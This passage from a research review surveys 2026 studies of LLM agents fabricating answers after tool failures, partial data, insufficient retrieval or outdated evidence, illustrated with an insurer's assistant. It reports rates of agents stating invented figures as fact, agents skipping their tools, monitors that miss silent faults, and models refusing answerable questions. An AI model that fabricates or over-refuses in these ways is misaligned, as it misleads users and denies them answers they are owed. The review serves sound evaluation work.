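| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
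| Permission denied | No | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Sometimes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Sometimes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | No | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | No | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or item not found | No | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Sometimes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data caused the most fabrication. In one run, the tool returned half of the rows in a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct 48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the injector removed no data, in some cases because the result had only one row.

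#### Accepting faulty data on first contact

When the fault produced partial or malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The paper calls this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent takes the faulty data as valid when it first sees it and builds its answer on it. There was little sign of agents fabricating after they had tried several times and run out of options.

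The paper also reports a fabrication rate of 20.7% in runs that retried a visibly failing call at most once, and 7.0% in runs that retried three or more times. This is weaker evidence for retrying than it looks, because partial data arrives with a success status and never counts as a visible failure, so all of those runs fall in the low-retry group. When a tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Forcing an assistant to retry may therefore do little to make it more honest.

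#### Changing only the returned content

Kaynar and colleagues varied what the tool returned while keeping the task, the tool and the point of failure the same, to separate the effect of the content from that of the fault. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable.

The empty result carried no error signal, yet it led to only 3.8 points more fabrication than the explicit denial, a gap that could easily be chance with about 324 runs for each payload. Fabrication increased more when the tool returned something the agent could use. The model in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* was also most often dishonest when a placeholder or corrupted value appeared in place of the answer, and much less often when the data were missing. An error signal helps, but the content returned without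 one seems to matter at least as much.

This also explains why cut-off results led to 3.5% dishonesty in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* but 38.3% fabrication in RetryRealistic. In the single lookups, the text stopped before the requested value, so the gap was visible. In RetryRealistic, the remaining rows of the sales table still gave a plausible total. The insurer needs to test both kinds of cut-off result. A passage that ends at "The excess for each lost-baggage claim is" resembles the single lookups. If a customer asks which of their items the policy covers and the search returns half of the list, the case resembles the sales table.

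*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), a broader comparison of seven models, also found that disturbed tool output did more damage than faults in the tool's description, the user's request or the running environment.

#### Checking answers before they go out

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabrications. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent gives its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals from the retrieved rows. The stronger model then checks whether the answer still addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

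| Outcome | No monitor | Code checks without the final model check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The design relies on code because, in an earlier attempt, the monitor model simply judged whether an answer was fabricated and blocked correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

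The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts supervising after a visible error, and partial data doesn't produce one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. The code checks have a similar gap, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. For the insurer, such a check would catch a £50 excess that the assistant invented after an empty search, but not one taken from the old policy.

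A simpler addition to the prompt, which told the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, had the same weakness. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% after partial data. An agent won't know to report missing data if it hasn't noticed the gap. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised overall fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% without changing the share of correct answers, which suggests that reasoning sometimes helps them notice missing data.

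#### How far to trust the labels

The judge in this study, Claude Opus 5.5, came from the same developer as one of the four agents. On a sample of 216 runs, two other Claude models agreed much more on outcomes (kappa 0.91) than on categories of behaviour (0.58). Even if the outcome labels are reliable, we can't tell from them whether the fault caused the wrong answer.

### Why the two studies disagree about visible errors

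In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the dishonest rate after a timeout was 0.0% under the deployment prompt and 1.2% under the neutral one. In RetryRealistic, 14.7% of runs with a timeout and 15.3% of runs with a denied permission ended in fabrication. Four differences between the studies could explain why the rates in RetryRealistic were higher.

Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong answer stated as fact as fabrication, even when an agent retrieves the right data and adds it up wrongly. A single lookup requires no addition, so their definition would leave the rate for signalled failures in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* at or near zero. It could raise the rate in any task that also allows ordinary mistakes.

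Such mistakes are likely after timeouts because half of the retries succeed, and an agent that answers wrongly after a successful retry wasn't missing any data. A denied permission never clears, so the 15.3% rate for denied permissions is harder to explain this way. The researchers also ran each agent 90 times without a fault, but the paper gives no fabrication rate for those runs, so readers can't tell how many of the wrong answers would have occurred anyway.

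The definition of fabrication can greatly change the measured rate. Singh reported a rate of 56.6%, counting replies such as "no transactions found" as fabrication when retrieval had failed but returned an empty result. The insurer's own rate is comparable only with those from studies that treat such replies the same way.

No model appears in both studies. In the payload swap, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after an explicit denial, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs. The overall rate of 16.0% implies an average of roughly 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5. So an agent can handle a visible failure honestly even in a longer task, but some agents are much worse at it than others. These differences between models could account for much of the gap between the studies, but only a test of the same models on both sets of tasks would confirm it.

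Task length may affect how often an agent fabricates missing data. In a longer task, the missing value may be only one of several inputs to the answer, so the agent can assume a value and continue. This is plausible, but neither study varied the length while keeping the fault the same. Kaynar and colleagues grade their tasks by difficulty and have released the traces, so someone could check whether fabrication rises with the number of calls.

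When retrieval fails, an agent with another way to find the answer may recover, or it may open the wrong file and report what it finds there. *When Tools Fail* tested agents on tasks that offered different numbers of alternatives. Agents recovered best when one tool could directly replace another, and did worse when there was no substitute or when the possible routes were more complicated. The benchmark doesn't count fabrications, so it doesn't show whether alternatives also lead to false answers.

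Alternative routes also mean that some agents will have seen evidence against the faulty data and others won't, and He and colleagues recommend reporting this difference.

The best-supported explanations are the models themselves and the ordinary mistakes possible in longer tasks. The prompt probably also contributes, since one sentence about honesty more than halved fabrication after denied permissions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral prompt in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* had no such sentence and there was still almost no dishonesty after an error.

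The insurer's question at turn 4 is a single lookup, so the low rates for signalled failures are the closer comparison, provided the error message reaches the model. If a customer asks for a payout that depends on the excess, the depreciation rule and the claim limit, and one of those searches times out, the task is closer to RetryRealistic. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that moving the error message to a different place in the conversation changed the agents' next action, so how the message is delivered can matter too.

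### Whether larger models cope better

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving to a larger model solves these problems. They used MCP-Injector, software that alters the traffic between an agent and its tools, and based its mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public tool projects. They ran two sizes of gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. Of the 1,350 runs, 450 had faults.

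The faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one ($p = 0.96$). With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one finished 95.6%, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. About half of the difference in completion rates was also present without faults.

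This is weak evidence that model size has no effect. The interval for the share of its score that each model kept was wide enough that either model could have had a substantial advantage. The larger model also encountered more faults per run (4.6 compared with 3.9). Both models had the same limit on conversation length, and the larger model's longer outputs reached it sooner. When the larger model did finish a run with faults, its answers scored slightly higher.

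The fault mix also matters for the insurer. Of the faults, 71.2% were explicit errors and 91.3% were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues warn that public bug reports over-represent persistent problems. Their injector also did not cut off results, so the study provides little evidence about partial data.

It does show that an agent can score well on a task without using the tool it was given. In 27 of the 450 runs with injected faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from a tool. One agent did every conversion in a unit-conversion task from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but only 1.2 for its use of tools. Agents gave similar answers in 21 of the 450 runs that passed through the injector without faults, so the faults were not the main cause.

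*When Tools Fail* found that larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Across six open models, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 4.88 percentage points in recovery from faults, compared with 17.85 points in tasks completed without faults. On that trend, going from 20 billion to 120 billion parameters would improve recovery by less than four points. MCP-Injector measures something slightly different, but its main comparison could easily have missed an effect that small. The trend is rough because the six models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

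Results on fabrication are also mixed. In RetryRealistic, the larger Llama model fabricated less often than the smaller one (18.7% compared with 25.9%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated about as often as the larger Llama while answering almost twice as many tasks correctly.

More capable models still have trouble with failures they must infer. In *When Tools Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.00% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25% when the tools had no faults. These rates fell to 5.75% and 6.75% when a tool once returned well-formed but wrong data, such as data that contradicted itself, even though a simple retry would have fixed the problem. A prompt that warned of faulty tools, told the agent to check each result and allowed it to stop and report a failure raised the completion rates to 27.75% and 43.25%.

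Even with that prompt, agents recovered from unsignalled faults about 37 percentage points less often than from signalled ones, averaged over all nine models. The insurer would probably gain more from turning silent search failures into explicit errors before they reach the model than from only switching to a larger model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* proposes the same change as future work but does not test it.

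## When the retrieved passages do not contain the answer

A document search can run without a fault and still return five passages that do not answer the question. Most RAG systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns the query $q$ and every passage $p$ into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the search scores each passage by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}.$$

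The search then returns the passages with the highest scores, often the top five. Unless the operator has set a minimum score, it returns a full list even if the collection has nothing on the subject. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page.

At turn 4, the insurer's search might return five current passages about delayed baggage, one of which reads "The excess for each delayed-baggage claim is £35." Unlike an empty or cut-off result, this one gives no obvious sign that anything is missing. The £35 is the kind of figure the answer needs, and the wording around it is close to what the answer would say.

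### Sufficient context

A passage can be relevant to a question without settling it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the definition that later studies build on. For a question $Q$ and retrieved context $C$, the context is sufficient if and only if there is some answer $A'$ that is plausible given the information in $C$. Software can check this before responding to a user because the check doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, sufficient context can still lead to a wrong answer, since $A'$ only has to be plausible.

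| What the search returns for "What is the excess for lost baggage?" | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Five passages on delayed baggage | No |
| The current policy, with £75 | Yes |
| The replaced policy, with £50 | Yes, although the answer is wrong |
| Both policies, with nothing to show which is current | No, because they contradict each other |
| £75 for Standard and £25 for Premium, both labelled | Yes, because the assistant can give both |

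Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label questions in this way, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They also compared how often three models of that time declined to answer when given retrieved context and when given none.

| Model | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
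| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall in how often models declined to answer is desirable, because retrieval made some of the questions answerable. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. The effect varies a lot between models, and GPT-4o's rate of declining hardly changed.

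The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think that most of these answers came from knowledge learned in training, and that others were lucky guesses or labelling errors. An assistant that is allowed to use general knowledge would therefore lose many good answers if its software blocked every reply based on insufficient context. The insurer would lose little, because its assistant is allowed to answer only from the policy documents.

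### Telling the model to say "unanswerable"

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. These seven show the range of results:

| Model | Answered with insufficient passages | Refused with sufficient passages |
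|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Models that answered fewer of the unanswerable questions usually refused more of the answerable ones, so each column is informative only alongside the other. Phi-4 answered 81.7% of the questions with sufficient passages and 40.0% of those without, a gap of 41.7 points. Qwen3-32B answered more of both kinds, with almost the same gap (39.6 points). SmolLM2-135M answered nearly all the questions of both kinds.

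Some of the refusals may have been justified, because the test cut every passage to 1,600 characters, which could have removed the answer from a few of the supposedly sufficient ones. All 12 models are also much weaker than the best commercial models of 2026, so these rates are not reliable estimates for the insurer's own assistant.

#### Near misses and easy cases

Chen and colleagues deliberately made the insufficient cases hard. They replaced a needed passage with a related one, deleted a needed passage, or kept the passage but asked a related question that it does not answer. They also measured how much easier the test would be with unrelated questions. On one dataset, counting the question's words in the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself, the same method was right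 57.3% of the time, where chance is 50%.

A tester would learn little from injecting passages about cancelled flights at turn 4, because almost any assistant can detect that they are off-topic. Passages about delayed baggage would be a much better test.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with different passages. In the "missing" condition, all five passages ranked high in the search but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan took one passage that contained the answer and replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another singer's name. The other four passages did not mention the correct answer.

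When instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across combinations of model and dataset. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error.

The 1% is far below the 40% to 99% that Chen and colleagues measured, although both studies used small open models and a similar instruction. Setiawan removed every supporting passage, while many of the insufficient cases in Chen's study kept part of the evidence or came very close to an answer. The reply format probably matters too. Setiawan's software forced every reply into a fixed form with a field that had to read either "answer" or "abstain". Even without the instruction, the models answered less than 4% of the questions with missing evidence in five of the six combinations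 of model and dataset, so the instruction made a large difference only in the sixth, where the rate fell from 26.7% to 1.0%. A required field may help because it makes the model choose before it answers, as the `retrieval_status` line did in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*.

Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure. This standard is severe because the prompt told the models to use only the context, and no passage contradicted the false one. On single-fact questions, the context was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so an instruction about insufficient context gave the models no reason to decline. The models declined more often on HotpotQA, whose questions need two passages. But the misleading condition supplied only one, so the models may have declined because the other was missing.

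Setiawan also tried three stronger measures:

| Measure | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supporting passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Separate model checks the passages against that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

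The simple instruction turned 378 answers to questions with supporting passages into refusals, and 45.8% of those answers had been correct. The comparison with memory was far more harmful, as it discarded about half of the questions that the model could answer correctly from good passages.

This comparison would not help the insurer. If the model has no confident answer from memory, the procedure accepts whatever the passages support, including the £50 excess from a replaced policy. If the model learned the old £50 figure in training, the procedure would reject the correct £75 because the two answers differ. Setiawan presents both memory-based checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend deploying them.

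### A test with 99% success on absent facts

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) reports a much better result with a similar instruction. Deng generated conversation histories for 50 fictional users and asked a 4-billion-parameter model about facts that each history did or did not contain. A search put the five closest pieces of that user's history into the prompt. The instruction was to say "no, we have not discussed that" if they were not relevant. The model responded correctly to 99.0% of the questions about absent facts. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.7%.

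These questions were unusually easy to decline. One was whether the user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy, and the expected answer was "no" or "never mentioned". The refusal sentence supplied in the prompt was also the correct answer, so a model that repeated it every time would have scored 100% on absent facts. In the insurer's case, an excess does exist, so "no" would be false, and the assistant has to say it could not find the figure.

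The material was also easy. Each search covered one person's short history, which leaves little room for near misses, and Deng attributes the high score to the results' visibly low relevance. An insurer's index leaves more room for near misses because it contains many excesses for many kinds of claim.

The same set-up recalled only 35.3% of the facts that were in the histories. That score does not separate refusals from wrong answers, but it is low enough that the 99.0% alone is not good evidence of good judgement.

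### What commercial systems do

Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial RAG products, and all three authors work for the vendor of one of them, CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this and have published their logs. They uploaded the same 1,000 web documents to every product, one for each of 1,000 factual questions. A later check showed that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They kept these 18 questions to test whether a product answers without support, and asked each one three times.

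| Product | Answered, out of 54 | Of those, factually correct | Declined, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53 | 33 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 | 3.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 | 11.1% |

Gemini's count of 53 is clearly higher than the other two. The 9 and the 12 do not differ reliably, since they correspond to three and four of the 18 questions. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's product received an instruction to decline if the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept one with each request. Gemini answered almost every time despite this instruction. It ran on a Flash model, one of Google's faster and cheaper ones, with reasoning at its lowest setting, so a stronger configuration might behave differently.

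CustomGPT.ai's product also declined to answer 289 times when the collected document did contain the answer, or in about 10% of such trials. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no citations. The product seems to decline when its search finds nothing, which requires a search that can return no results. Gemini's search attached passages to almost every request, and Gemini almost always answered.

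Passages attached to an answer are weak evidence that the answer is right. Outside the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini's gave 70, nearly all with retrieved passages attached.

Do Rosario and colleagues also propose a score in which a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If a system has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

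$$p - k(1 - p),$$

which is positive only when $p > k/(k+1)$. They use $k = 4$, so a system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. The insurer can choose its own $k$ by deciding how many right answers it would give up to avoid quoting one wrong excess. With $k = 9$, for example, the assistant would need to be 90% sure.

### Answers as the evidence gets worse

Retrieval can also get worse gradually. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) gave each retrieved passage a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced by a random one from the collection. The test used 500 questions, four search configurations and FLAN-T5-base, a small older model. It scored answers by mean F1, which measures their word overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

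| Chance of replacing each passage | Questions with a passage from the right source | Mean F1 | F1 divided by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 0.548 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 0.485 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 0.442 | 0.79 |

The last column, calculated here from the other two, hardly changes, so answer quality fell at roughly the same rate as the share of questions for which the model received the right source. Replacing that source with random passages removed evidence, but there is little sign that the random passages also confused the model. Passages about a similar subject could do more harm.

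The prompt instructed the model to write "NOT_FOUND" if the answer was absent, but a refusal scores zero on F1. The fall from 0.548 to 0.442 could therefore reflect refusals, invented answers or both. The noisy runs are also hard to compare with the clean ones. Mean F1 at 10% noise was higher than the averages for clean runs with two passages (0.510) or five (0.426), although those averages cover more passage lengths. Only the trend across the three noise levels is safe to use.

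### Questions that the passages partly cover

A customer might ask, "What's the excess for lost baggage, how long do I have to claim, and is my laptop covered?" If the passages answer only the first two parts, the reply should answer those two and not the third. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part separately in a pilot with 30 cases. Each case combined a three-part question with reference text that covered one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times.

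When the prompt only supplied the reference text, Haiku made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say when it did not cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold answers for 7% of the parts the text did cover.

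The errors that remained were mostly overstatements. One text said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model turned this into an unqualified "no". For the insurer, the equivalent would be a reply that changes the passage's "We usually pay within 30 days" to "We pay within 30 days". A check that only looks for the number 30 would miss this.

Overstatements are hard to count. With the instruction in place, Haiku as the judge found unsupported additions in 2% of Haiku's answers to the covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi, who wrote the cases and did all the hand labelling, agreed only moderately with either judge on the final version (kappa 0.52 and 0.61). The instruction worked much better here than for Chen and colleagues, even though Mohammadi designed the incomplete texts to tempt models into unsupported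 conclusions about the uncovered parts. The texts were short, which may have made the gaps easier to notice.

### Checking the passages before the model answers

Chen and colleagues propose a separate check called RINSE that processes the question and the passages before the main model writes anything. It combines three scores. For the coverage score, RINSE splits the question into short overlapping pieces and searches the passages for support for each one. For the answer-span score, a small question-answering model compares the best candidate answer in any passage with the option "no answer". For the cross-passage score, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question with the five best passages, and RINSE measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient evidence produced in training.

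Larger sets of passages tend to score higher whatever they contain, so the check corrects for their number before adding the scores:

$$s(q, E) = \sum_{r} \frac{h_r(q, E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Here $h_r$ is the raw score from reader $r$ for question $q$ and passages $E$, and $c_r$ is the correction for the number of passages. The mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ put the three scores on the same scale.

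Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method. GPT-6 Luna, a much larger commercial model, scored 78.4%, but its output was limited to yes or no. It gave both sets the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half a success. RINSE's lead may therefore be partly due to its finer scale. On sets returned by real search engines, the gap was small (81.3% against 80.0%).

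Asking the answering model how sure it is did badly on unfamiliar facts, though it would be simpler. On a dataset of invented news events, four methods that judged a generated answer scored between 50.3% and 52.0%, practically chance, while RINSE scored 77.3%. Like the invented events, the insurer's terms are something the model cannot be expected to know.

The check took 36.5 milliseconds for a typical question on one data-centre graphics processor, and about 600 milliseconds for the slowest 5%. As a gate in front of the 12 models, it had a modest effect:

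| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with insufficient passages | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| Answered with sufficient passages | 86.1% | 78.3% |

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval fails. Suppose the insurer's search returns insufficient passages at 100 of every 1,000 turns. At these rates, the gate would stop about 12 unsupported answers and about 70 answers to questions that the passages cover. The gate would do better if retrieval failed more often, or if the insurer lowered the threshold and accepted that more unsupported answers would get through.

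### What each option misses

A builder can also set a minimum similarity score and discard every passage below it. The score measures only how close a passage is to the question, so a passage about delayed baggage can score high on a question about lost baggage. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared RINSE with relevance scorers more elaborate than plain cosine similarity. Those scorers picked the sufficient set only 55% to 75% of the time.

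The next table applies the findings to the insurer. Its entries are predictions to test, not measurements.

| What the search returns at turn 4 | Instruction to decline | Similarity threshold | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages on cancelled flights | Usually works | Works if set high enough | Usually works |
| Passages on delayed baggage | Often fails | Fails | Catches some |
| The replaced policy, with £50 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
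| The excess, but not whether laptops are covered | Usually works, with some overstatement | Lets everything through | May block the whole reply |
| The right passage in unusual wording | Sometimes refuses | May discard it | Sometimes rejects it |

The insurer should start with the instruction, because it takes almost no effort and is the only one of the three that lets the assistant answer part of a question. A required field for "answer" or "abstain" is also easy to add. A low threshold can then remove passages that are plainly off the subject. If no passages remain, the software can report a failure to the model instead of giving it misleading results.

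A failed sufficiency check is more useful as a reason to search again than as a reason to refuse. Chen and colleagues and Joren and colleagues both mention searching again as an option. In the example above, each of the 70 false alarms would then lead to a second search instead of a refusal. The second search may find the lost-baggage clause if it is in the index and a badly rewritten query missed it. If the clause is not there, the assistant can say so after two attempts.

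These studies scored each question on its own, whereas MTRAG includes unanswerable questions within longer conversations. The insurer therefore still has to test these options on its full eight-turn script. In that script, if the assistant needlessly refuses to answer at turn 4, it also won't have the figure from that turn to reuse at turn 6.

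## When evidence retrieved earlier has expired or been removed

Evidence that supports a correct answer when the system first stores or retrieves it can become useless later, because the facts change or the application deletes the text to save space. Suppose the insurer's lost-baggage excess rose from £50 to £75 this year. When the customer asks for the excess at turn 4, the assistant could lack good evidence in any of three ways.

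| Case | What happened | What the model could notice at turn 4 | What it could not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated index | Staff never replaced the old policy, so the search returns £50 | An expiry date, if the passage has one and the prompt gives today's date | Anything wrong, if the passage has no date |
| Mid-conversation change | The search at turn 2 correctly returned £50. The insurer then published the new policy, but the old passage is still in the history | Two different figures, if it searches again | The change, if it doesn't search again, or which figure is current, if neither passage has a date |
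| Removed text | The search at turn 2 returned the current policy, but the application then summarised or cut the history | A gap, if nothing about the excess remains | What a summary left out, if the summary reads as complete |

A language model has no clock, so it can't tell whether an expiry date has passed unless the application supplies today's date. A policy is unlikely to change during a ten-minute chat, but it could easily change before a customer resumes a conversation from last month. Evidence can also be both expired and removed. If a system keeps its replies but not the passages behind them, as in MTRAG, the history at turn 4 contains the assistant's "£50" without the clause or its date.

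### When the only copy is out of date

When the index is outdated, the model has nothing to compare the old policy with. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in a similar position. In each of 150 scenarios, the model had to choose among three options, such as which airline to book, and the only relevant information was an outdated note. The models followed the note in 92% to 100% of cases.

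Most people would do the same if they had a single note and could not decline to answer, so this result reflects the evidence more than the models. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, where the model could decline, most replies were honest when values were outdated or unavailable. If the old passage has no date, a larger model is unlikely to solve the insurer's problem, and the insurer has to correct the index.

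### When the old and new text are both available

In another 150 scenarios, Hu and Ramachandran also put the current value in the prompt. They then made the outdated note look more and more trustworthy, for example by giving it a later date than the current value.

| Model size | Followed the old value when it was the only one | Followed it beside the current value | Followed it when it looked most trustworthy |
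|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 92% | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 99% | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A false date misled the larger models most. On average, it raised reliance on the old value by 52 to 56 percentage points in the two larger models and by 15 to 26 points in the two smaller ones. A difference of one day was enough to have this effect. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they seem to have applied a sensible rule to false information.

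The insurer could accidentally give the old policy a false date by uploading it again, if the software labels each passage with its upload date. The old policy would then appear to be the newest document in the index. The software should instead label each passage with the date its terms take effect. All four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the insurer should measure this effect on its own assistant.

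#### Text that changes after the agent has read it

In those scenarios the prompt always contained the current value, but an agent that read the policy at turn 2 has only the old text until it searches again. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) reproduced this in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* with 40 questions about facts in local files. They put a false fact in a file, let the agent read it, restored the true fact, and graded the agent's answer against the restored file.

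The researchers compared four ways of handling a change to a file the agent had already read. In the first three, the agent received no notice, received an alert that the file had changed, or had to view the old and new text side by side before answering. The fourth used the researchers' own software, Concord, which recorded the source of each piece of text in the prompt. When a source changed slightly, Concord corrected the text in place. After a larger edit, it removed the text and made the agent read the file again.

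| Correct answers out of 40 | No notice | Alert | Side-by-side view | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when the agent then reread the file. In the GLM 5.2 runs, agents that reread it were right in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 6 of 22 for those that did not. The agents chose whether to reread, so part of this gap may come from differences between the questions.

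The results without a notice may be too optimistic for the insurer, because the true facts came from a public set of questions and the models may have known some of them already. Concord's perfect score also comes from a small test in which every change passed through a channel that the software monitored.

#### Changes that nobody states

The new policy states its excess plainly, but people often reveal changes indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. Both remarks appear in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens.

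Each scenario has three test questions. In half of the scenarios, the fact itself changes, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the broken leg. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Example | Same fact changes | Related fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution: recognising the change | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
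| Premise resistance: rejecting a question that assumes the old fact | As the user cycles daily, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Implicit policy adaptation: applying the change without a hint | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the language models tested, at 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Gemini usually recognised a change when asked about it directly, but it mostly accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. A customer who wrote down the old figure might ask, "With the £50 excess, what would I get back on £900?" The assistant would have to correct the customer as well as do the subtraction.

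Some test scenarios are debatable. One treats a remark about a bark scorpion in the user's boot as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user might be travelling, so failing such an item does not necessarily show poor judgement.

### How a model can hold an update and not use it

When a model gives an old value even though the new one is in its prompt, it may have lost track of the update or failed to select the new value. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of open models to find out which. Its benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), contains conversations in which a user's preference changes several times, for instance from gluten-free to Mediterranean meals, and the full history stays in the prompt.

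The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current preference from 21 possible values using the model's internal numbers at the point where it begins its answer. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 82.2%. With randomly reassigned labels, it was only 3.2% to 6.4%.

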